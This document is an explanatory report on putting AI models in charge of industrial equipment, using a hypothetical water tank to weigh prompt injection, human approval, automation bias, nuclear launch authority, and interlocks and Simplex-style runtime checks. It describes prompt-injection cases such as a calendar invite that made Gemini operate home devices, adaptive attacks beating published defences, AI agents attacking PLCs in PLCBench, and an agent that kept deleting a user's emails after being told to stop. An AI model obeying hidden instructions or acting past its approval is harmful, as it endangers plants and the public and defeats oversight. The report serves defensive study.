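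Google DeepMind had a higher success rate on a narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest model for controlling robots on November 10. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the trial's length. A factory can probably tolerate one failure in 25 if a worker notices the missing bracket, but a water company couldn't accept that failure rate from a valve.

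At Mercedes-Benz, one model kept track of the steps and a second moved the arms and hands. In earlier robot tests by Anthropic, its models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. This may explain why dividing the work helps.

In industrial plants, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) already do the fast, precise work, so a general-purpose model would only have to choose the target value. That is much easier than loading a dishwasher, so scores on robot tasks are a poor guide to how soon LLMs could run a plant. Connecting a model to equipment isn't much of an obstacle either. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. After five rounds, the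 model had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### What nine agencies advise

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners predates these robot results, and it doesn't recommend that operators keep AI out of their plants. Its firmest position is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. The water company could ask an LLM when to run the pumps, but it shouldn't let one decide whether a level of 94% is an emergency.

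The agencies also advise against giving an AI system persistent access to OT, which is the reason for the push-based design. Where AI does control equipment, they want operators to limit how much it does without human involvement, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest defining conditions that require a person to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or two sensors disagree. The operator should also decide beforehand how badly the AI has to perform before the plant falls back to ordinary automation or manual control.

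"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the existing cases show how much it permits. The AI controlling the ENEOS tower moves valves without anyone approving each movement, which would break a strict rule requiring a person in the loop. But it works within fixed limits, and operators can return to ordinary control. Google's 2018 system fits the advice less well, because the cloud had to send commands into the data centre every five minutes. The system's safety depended heavily on local checks of those commands.

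The agencies tell operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Sakura made a similar point, saying that ENEOS hadn't wanted to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) recommends adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

Some operators may get AI without choosing it, because makers now build it into some OT devices. The agencies expect more devices whose AI can modify how equipment is controlled. They advise operators to make suppliers disclose these features and provide a way to turn them off. They also want plants to log an AI system's actions under its own identity. If the tank overflows, an investigator could then tell whether the model or an operator had raised the set point.

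### Reaching the AI instead of the equipment

An outsider who can't reach the tank's PLC may still be able to reach something that the AI reads. A system like the one at ENEOS reads sensor data, and someone who can falsify that usually has access to the plant already. An LLM also reads text, and plants receive a lot of it from outside, including contractors' reports, suppliers' manuals and emails.

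This leaves the model open to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. This can happen because an LLM receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. An ordinary PLC program doesn't have this weakness, because it treats a level reading only as a number.

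If a hidden instruction in a maintenance report makes the water company's AI system raise the set point to 97%, the firewall lets the command through because it comes from a permitted machine with a valid login. The attacker never connects to the plant. Unfamiliar protocols stopped many of the agents in PLCBench, but the company's system is already set up to communicate with the PLC.

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in a calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini assistant open the shutters in an apartment, switch off the lights and turn on the boiler. They had warned Google months before publishing, and Google said it had added protections and knew of no real attacks that used the method. These devices are far less critical than the equipment in a water plant, but the researchers didn't have to break into any of them because the user had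 deliberately connected them to the assistant.

### How well do the defences work?

Developers train models to ignore hidden instructions, filter the text that models read, and make assistants ask before they do anything risky. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

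Those findings are a year old, and the models have probably improved since. Along with its new robot model, DeepMind released a test of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests to a robot as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. That looks much better than the older findings, but the test measures resistance to jailbreaks, in which the person instructing the model tries to get around its safety rules. In prompt injection, the instructions come from someone the model shouldn't obey at all, and a model could be good at resisting one and bad at resisting the other. A fixed list of prompts also can't adapt to the defence as a real attacker would.

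An attacker who made 200 independent attempts against a defence that stopped 99.5% of hidden instructions would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That risk may be tolerable if the worst result is a badly worded email, but much less so if a single success can drain a town's water tank.

It is safer to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to restrict what it can do when that happens. The water company could have an LLM summarise the maintenance reports for its staff, and have a separate model choose the set point from sensor readings alone. A hidden instruction could then corrupt the summary, but it couldn't move the valve unless a person acted on that summary. The company would give up some convenience, since a single agent could read that a pump was out for repair and adjust the set point accordingly. Suppliers will probably want to sell that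 agent, and a busy utility may well want it.

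## Can human approval stop AI decisions from being carried out automatically?

If the water company buys an agent that reads maintenance reports and chooses the tank's set point, it can require an operator to approve every change. If a hidden instruction led the agent to request a level of 97%, the operator would see the request on screen and could refuse it. The operator's decision would depend partly on the software and partly on how many harmless requests he or she had already approved that day.

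### Four ways to divide a decision

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without any human involvement. Four of these levels are enough to cover the tank example. Suppose the AI calculates that the set point should rise from 60% to 75%.

| Arrangement | What happens | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
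| AI advises | The operator reads the suggestion and types in 75% | The set point stays at 60% |
| AI acts after approval | The operator presses "accept" and the software sends the change | The set point stays at 60% |
| AI acts unless vetoed | The software sends the change after a minute unless the operator cancels it | The set point rises to 75% |
| AI acts alone | The software sends the change at once and logs it | The set point rises to 75% |

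The last column matters most, because operators are sometimes at lunch, asleep or dealing with other alarms. An operator's absence means a missed opportunity to save electricity under the first two arrangements, but an unchecked AI decision under the other two.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results. At ENEOS, operators were on the loop, because they could stop the AI at any time but didn't approve each valve movement. Companies use the terms loosely, however, and might well describe such a plant as keeping "humans in the loop".

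An AI that only advises and one that acts after human approval look similar on screen, but they need different network connections. The advisory AI can run on the office network and receive data through a one-way gateway. An AI that acts after approval needs a working path into the control network, and that path exists whether or not anyone has approved an action.

### Where the approval step has to be

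Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, which the model would probably follow most of the time, but nothing in the software enforced it.

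A stronger version puts the check in the program that runs the model's commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off all these prompts, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to constant prompts was an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

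Even a prompt that nobody can switch off covers only commands that pass through that program. If an intruder steals the agent's login, or the agent finds another way to reach the PLC, no prompt appears. The water company would do better to put the check in its supervisory software, which could reject any new set point that lacks a digital signature from a key on a small device the operator carries. The AI could then draft a change but couldn't sign it. To get around this, someone would have to steal the key, deceive the operator, or send commands straight to the PLC. Sending commands directly would be easy if the PLC accepted them from any machine that could reach it, so the company would also have to make sure that only the supervisory software could reach it. If the operator leaves the key plugged into the control room PC, any program running on that PC may be able to use it.

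The signature also has to cover the exact command. Otherwise the operator might approve 75% while the software sends 97%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for office agents that ties each approval to the details the person saw and checks again if they change. The gate also keeps its own record of what the agent has done, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account. In tests with one agent, it cut the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. In those tests the gate ran automatically and blocked anything its monitor judged to be a violation or couldn't assess, so the result supports enforced checks more than it supports human approval.

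### How much time a reviewer has

When the AI has to wait for approval, the operator can take as long as he or she likes to decide, because the tank stays at 60% in the meantime. If the AI acts alone, a bad set point can fill the tank from 60% to 95% in as little as 70 seconds after it takes effect. The inlet valve takes 8 seconds to shut, so someone watching may have only 62 seconds to notice the mistake and undo it.

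That is enough time for one decision by someone already looking at the screen. When Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge an agent's requests, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt. With two other screens that showed enough background to judge the request properly, the medians were 33 and 39 seconds. Two decisions in a row at 39 seconds each would take 78 seconds, and by then the tank could be above its damage level. An operator responsible for a dozen sites may not have the right screen open.

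Human approval is often impossible on a power grid. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, protective relays typically detect the fault and open a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second. A person can't read an alarm in that time, so requiring approval would effectively disable the protection.

Maintenance planning is at the other extreme. If an AI system predicts that a pump bearing will fail within a month, the planner has days to look at the data, send someone to listen to the pump and get a second opinion. Most decisions about running a plant fall between these cases, and an owner can often choose how much time to allow for review. A set point that changes once a day gives an operator much more time than one that changes every five minutes, but it saves less electricity.

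### Do people notice bad advice?

People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or accept a wrong recommendation that they could have checked. The second error is easier to measure, and several recent experiments have measured it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to check the advice, members of the public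 switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. These percentages seem to be out of all easier trials with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those, so the rates when it was wrong would be roughly 18% and 8%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped. It may have, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right before any advice appeared, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can tell the aircraft apart has less reason to take advice. The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

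AI can mislead experts even in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. The AI made them more accurate overall, but its wrong estimates also overturned judgements the experts had got right on their own, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

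The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work.

There is also evidence that some experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no bias in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing their real jobs found weak bias or none. A plant operator is more like those experts, because operators have to deal with the results of a bad decision, such as an overflowing tank.

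A person can also make things worse by distrusting a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### After the fiftieth prompt

In these experiments, people made at most a few dozen judgements and knew that judging was their task. Users of AI agents see permission requests all day while trying to do other work.

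The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

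Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But the company's figures from real users are consistent with the study's results. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People seem to read a plan because it is about what they want, while a request to run one command mostly interrupts them.

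Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

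Yan studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Another group set standing rules beforehand and blocked about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many sensible people would allow, so these results make the participants look a bit more careless than they were. Still, all the groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that an operator's confidence in an approval step is poor evidence that it works.

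Human approval sometimes fails because the prompt doesn't explain what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and unclear prompts played a part in 31. Prompts at a plant could easily have the same flaw. An operator would learn almost nothing from "Write 970 to register 40012", whereas "raise the tank's target from 60% to 97%, which is above the damage level" would be hard to approve by accident.

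Hossain and colleagues tested whether more informative approval screens help people refuse harmful requests, giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. People who saw a bare prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a short statement of the combined effect approved 24.2%. A plain log in time order lowered the rate to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all. The study was too small to establish that the summary was better than the log. The fuller screens also made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

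Earlier steps matter because two requests that look harmless separately can be harmful together. In the study's main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. At the water company, an AI system might ask on Monday to raise the high-level alarm to 98% because of false alarms, and on Thursday to raise the set point to 94%. A different operator might approve each request, and neither would have made an obvious mistake.

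### What a 90% reviewer misses

Suppose the water company finds an operator who catches 90% of harmful proposals, far better than most of the people in these studies. If 20 harmful proposals arrive and each has an independent 90% chance of being caught, the operator has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of catching them all and on average misses two. An AI that proposes a set point every hour makes 8,760 proposals a year, so 20 harmful ones in a year would be only one in 438.

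Real mistakes aren't independent. An operator might miss several in one bad night and then none for months, which would make a perfect year more likely than 12%. But this helps little against a deliberate attacker, who can reuse one kind of request after finding that the operator always accepts it.

A second reviewer would help a lot if the two made unrelated mistakes. Two people who each catch 90% would together catch 99%, and the chance of catching all 20 would rise to about 82%. But if they both read the same AI-written summary, they will tend to miss the same things.

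The other reviewer could be a machine. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. These results don't carry over directly to a plant, because a check designed for software commands may not be able to assess water levels as a trained operator can. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

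### Nuclear launch

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a missile once it is launched, and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and provoke retaliation. Waiting is also less risky than it might seem, because a country with missiles on hidden submarines can still respond after an attack.

The best-known example is from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the warning. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

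American policy on AI and nuclear weapons sets out a clear principle but gives little detail. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, in the text published by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The passage is a statement of policy that sets no penalty, and it concerns what happens after the president has decided. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

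On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. But the statement isn't binding and doesn't define human control, and neither country can check what the other has automated.

Congress has also considered firmer rules. A Senate bill, S.4113, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In October, the Center for American Progress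 was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

Some strategists see a reason to automate nuclear retaliation without requiring human approval. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy might hope that a leader would lose their nerve or die before ordering retaliation, but automation would remove that hope. A government that feared a surprise attack might find this attractive, even though there would be no one like Petrov to doubt a false alarm.

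### Deciding in name only

Human approval may offer little protection if AI has shaped everything the person approving the decision sees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, warned in September 2026 that AI was already entering nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage it (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*). Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify a leader's blind spots, speed up escalation and bury the leader in information during a crisis. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection and briefing, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide, with no realistic way to check an AI system's conclusion that an attack is under way.

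*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test philosophers have for human control. The system must respond to the person's reasons, and someone who understood the system and could influence it must be responsible for the outcome. A president who presses a button because a screen shows a confirmed attack may not meet the second condition, despite having full legal authority.

AI may also make warnings more reliable. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to rule out false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also recognise a faulty sensor, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. As a warning, Agahi cites the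 strike on an elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, which killed more than 150 people during a war in which the US military used AI to identify potential targets. That use doesn't by itself establish that AI chose the school.

Petrov's warning also came from a machine, so relying on machines doesn't by itself make a human decision meaningless. He could doubt the satellites because he had other evidence, including radar that worked differently. An AI system that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment could remove that independent check, because an error in the merging would affect everything the officer saw. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines such sources. Officers would have more meaningful control if they could still see each source separately.

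In November, the Arms Control Association called for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards (*AI and Nuclear Command*, 2026). One example would be a rule that two kinds of sensor, with no shared AI between them, must independently confirm an attack. A rival would find it hard to verify compliance, but a government could still benefit from adopting the rule alone.

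### When approval works

The evidence on human approval looks bad mainly because so much of it comes from requests that are frequent, rushed and hard to understand. Approval is much more likely to work when requests are few, the approver has time and can check the facts independently, and somebody can undo a mistake.

| Decision | Few requests? | Time to think? | Easy to check? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
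| Replacing a pump bearing | Yes | Days | Yes | Mostly |
| Tank set point, once a day | Yes | Hours | Yes | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Tank set point, every five minutes | No | Minutes | Yes, but tedious | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| New PLC program written by AI | Yes | Days | Only for an expert | Yes, before it causes damage |
| Clearing a fault on a power line | No | None | No | Usually |
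| Nuclear launch | Yes | Minutes | Hardly | No |

Nuclear launch has only the first of these advantages. It should still require a human decision, because refusing is much safer than approving by mistake. The person may not catch every false alarm, so the quality of the warning matters a great deal.

For the water tank, the company could redesign the requests rather than rely on the operator to be more attentive. Each morning, the AI could propose a plan for the day, such as keeping the level between 50% and 75% and filling mostly at night. The operator would check it against the weather and the repair schedule and sign it. The AI could then adjust the set point within that range on its own, but would need approval for anything outside it. This replaces 24 hourly requests with one, and the figures from Claude Code suggest that people take plans more seriously than single commands.

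Human approval is also useful before a company gives an AI system more freedom. ENEOS had its AI's recommendations reviewed for six months, which let the company see where its operators disagreed with the AI. But those operators already knew how to run the tower by hand. CISA and its partners warn that this skill may fade once staff rely on AI. Staff without it might not recognise a bad recommendation.

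The daily plan works only if something enforces the approved range while the operator is doing other work. If the operator has approved levels below 75% but the AI, or someone who has taken it over, can still send a command for 97% overnight, the supervisory software or the PLC has to reject that command automatically.

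## Can equipment be built to refuse dangerous commands from any source?

If someone sends a command to fill the tank to 97% at three in the morning, the operator who approved the day's plan is probably asleep. The company could put an automatic check in the supervisory software, in the PLC, or in separate equipment wired to the inlet valve. An intruder who sends commands straight to the PLC bypasses the supervisory software, and one who rewrites the PLC's program can delete any limit stored there. A separate device that shuts the valve when the tank reaches a high level still works in both cases. It works the same way whether the command came from an operator, an intruder or an AI model.

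Engineers were building such devices long before anyone worried about AI, because operators make mistakes and controllers break.

### Interlocks, relays and safety systems

An interlock blocks an action while some condition makes it dangerous. A toilet cistern has a mechanical one, a float that rises with the water and closes the inlet. A larger float valve could keep the water company's tank from overflowing, and no message sent over a network could hold it open. Someone would have to visit the tank with a spanner to change the valve's limit, which would be inconvenient for the company but much harder for an intruder on another continent.

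A hard-wired relay (an electrically operated switch) does a similar job with electricity, and its circuit contains no software for anyone to rewrite. When the water reaches a float switch high in the tank, the switch cuts the current to the relay, which cuts the power to the inlet valve. The valve needs a spring that closes it when the power goes, because an ordinary motorised valve would stay open. A broken wire or a power cut then also shuts the valve, so the most likely faults stop the filling instead of removing the protection.

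Plants with many hazards usually need something more flexible. A safety system typically consists of sensors, a logic solver (a computer that applies the safety rules) and final control elements such as shut-off valves, according to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the system "trips" and makes the process safe. It can also require two of three level sensors to agree before it trips, so that one broken sensor can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. But a logic solver runs software, so an attacker who can reach it may be able to change the rules.

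### Where to set the trip

A trip at the tank's damage level of 95% would come too late, because water keeps flowing in for the 8 seconds that the valve takes to shut, and the sensor may read 1 point too low. The trip therefore has to act as soon as

level + fastest filling × shut-off time + sensor error = damage limit.

For the tank, this gives a trip point of 95 − (0.5 × 8) − 1 = 90%.

In the worst case, the sensor reads 90% when the true level is 91%. Water then enters at the full rate for all 8 seconds and adds 4 points, so the level stops at 95%. If the trip holds the valve shut whenever the reading is 90% or more, no sequence of commands can take the level past 95%.

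The calculation doesn't depend on which commands are sent, so it also covers commands that nobody thought of. An AI could raise the set point to 97%, or open and close the valve a thousand times in a pattern no engineer would try. At worst, it would reach the trip point with the valve wide open, and the calculation is already based on that case.

A trip at exactly 90% leaves no margin. If the device checks the level ten times a second, it may act a tenth of a second late, which adds another 0.05 points, so a careful engineer would choose 89% or lower.

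In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states a system is allowed to be in from the smaller set that is actually safe. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A car travelling at speed *v* whose brakes slow it at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so a safety device has to brake before the remaining distance falls below that. The tank at 93% with its valve wide open is likewise undamaged, but no adjustment of the valve will reliably prevent damage.

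### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are correct and the equipment works. The table shows how each assumption could fail. The trip stays set at 90% in every row except the last, where an intruder changes it.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum filling rate is correct | A new pump raises it to 0.8 points a second | 97.4% |
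| The sensor is honest | The reading stays at 40% | The tank overflows |
| The valve works | Wear means it takes 20 seconds to shut | The tank overflows |
| Nobody can rewrite the trip from the control network | An intruder raises the trip point to 99% | The tank overflows |

The new pump may be the easiest to overlook, because whoever orders it may not know that the trip point depended on the old one. Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that a guarantee based on a model of a system is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. The usual remedy is to allow for a range of behaviour, such as every filling rate up to the fastest that the pipe could physically permit with any pump.

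The trip needs regular testing for wear, since a valve that has stood open for years may stick when it has to close. False sensor readings and reprogramming of the trip are also security problems. If the trip shares its level sensor with the PLC, a single false reading defeats both. The trip is safer with its own sensor, wiring and shut-off valve, and with no connection that lets a machine on the control network change its settings.

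### Limits in the wrong place

In PLCBench, AI agents attacked real PLCs running simulated processes. The test shows what can happen when protection works but acts at the wrong point. The last column counts only attempts in which the agent had changed a value that the process used.

| Process | Harmful state | When protection acted | Harm sustained for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Level at 90% | 25 of 34 |
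| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | Temperature above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated vessel | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Level above 90%, or above 85% and rising fast | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | Tank 3 above 85%, with tank 4 between 45% and 60% | Tank 3 or 4 above 95% | 11 of 33 |

In the single tank, an agent could do the required harm by holding the level between 85% and 90%, where the protection would not act. If damage to the water company's tank also began at 85%, a trip at 90% would not prevent it, and the trip would have to be lowered to 85 − 4 − 1 = 80%.

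Lowering a trip usually means the company can no longer fill the tank as full before a hot weekend. It would have taken away very little usable capacity in PLCBench's tank, since the normal control program stopped filling at 65%.

The researchers wrote these control programs and chose the harmful states themselves, so the results don't show that real plants set their trips too high. But the same mistake could easily happen in practice. For example, an engineer might set a trip to stop the tank bursting, and years later somebody might install electrical equipment where it would flood at a lower level.

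When the level in the heated vessel rose too high, its protection shut the inlet and opened the drain but left the heater as it was. That was a reasonable response to a high level, but the harm came from a high level and a high temperature together. In the four linked tanks, harm could occur without any single tank reaching its limit.

A plant could add rules for combinations, such as switching off the heater whenever the level passes 80%. But it is hard to know which combinations matter, because twenty measurements form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers can dismiss most of these because the measurements are unrelated, but an attacker could use any dangerous combination the engineers miss.

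Even with better limits, the protection would have had another weakness, because it acted on sensor readings that the PLCs stored where an agent could overwrite them. PLCBench recommends that, where the consequences justify it, safety mechanisms shouldn't rely on values that someone can change through the same interface as the controller.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A trip usually stops the process, which is fine for filling a tank but not for flying an aircraft. Runtime assurance is a more general method that checks a system while it runs and steps in when necessary, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the main controller is safe. The best-known version is Simplex, an architecture the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

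Simplex combines a complex controller that works well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the system and lets the complex controller run until the system nears a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, then switches to the simple one. In a dissertation supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a general way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

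Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

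Nobody can check a control command in quite that way, because there may be no agreed right answer. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. A set point of 75% may waste electricity, but the simple controller could still bring the tank back to 60% without damage, so the AI's command is allowed.

The Boeing 777 is Sha's main example. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

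The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system detected an imminent collision, which it could do without working out what was wrong with the pilot.

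Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when they change that controller. This is a big advantage when the main controller is an AI model, because the water company could replace its model every month and keep the same trip. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance isn't a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. That seems right, since a model that sets off the trip every night is safe in a narrow sense but not much use.

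*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. If all three share a computer, malware may corrupt them all. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so that an infected complex controller can't interfere with them.

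It can also be hard to prove that a backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the checks would prevent collisions. The backup no longer has to be simple, but the checks still have to be correct.

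### Testing an AI's action before allowing it

Large AI models strengthen the case for runtime checks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's high test scores don't establish that the whole system containing it is safe, and that models of this size are hard to verify directly by mathematical proof. They recommend keeping such models out of direct control and using a Simplex-style layer to enforce safety during operation. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't provide evidence that this approach works.

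Proposals from language models are harder to test because they may come as general instructions, such as "drain the tank moderately for ten minutes". Software has to turn these into numbers first. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and tests it on recorded data from a research water treatment plant.

Their system first forecasts the water level. If the forecast passes a critical threshold, it prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for three ways to lower the level, each with a draining rate and a duration. It rejects any proposal that would add water or exceed the equipment's limits. It adjusts the forecast for each remaining proposal and picks the proposal with the lowest predicted peak.

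The researchers added simulated attacks to the data and ran 15 trials. The system kept the predicted level below the threshold in five of them, compared with four and two for versions that used other forecasting methods. It never carried out a physically invalid action.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulation simply takes the original forecast and subtracts the water the proposal is supposed to drain. Any draining proposal within the limits therefore looks better than doing nothing, even if the drain valve is jammed. The trials also moved no real water, so they can't show how a plant would have responded.

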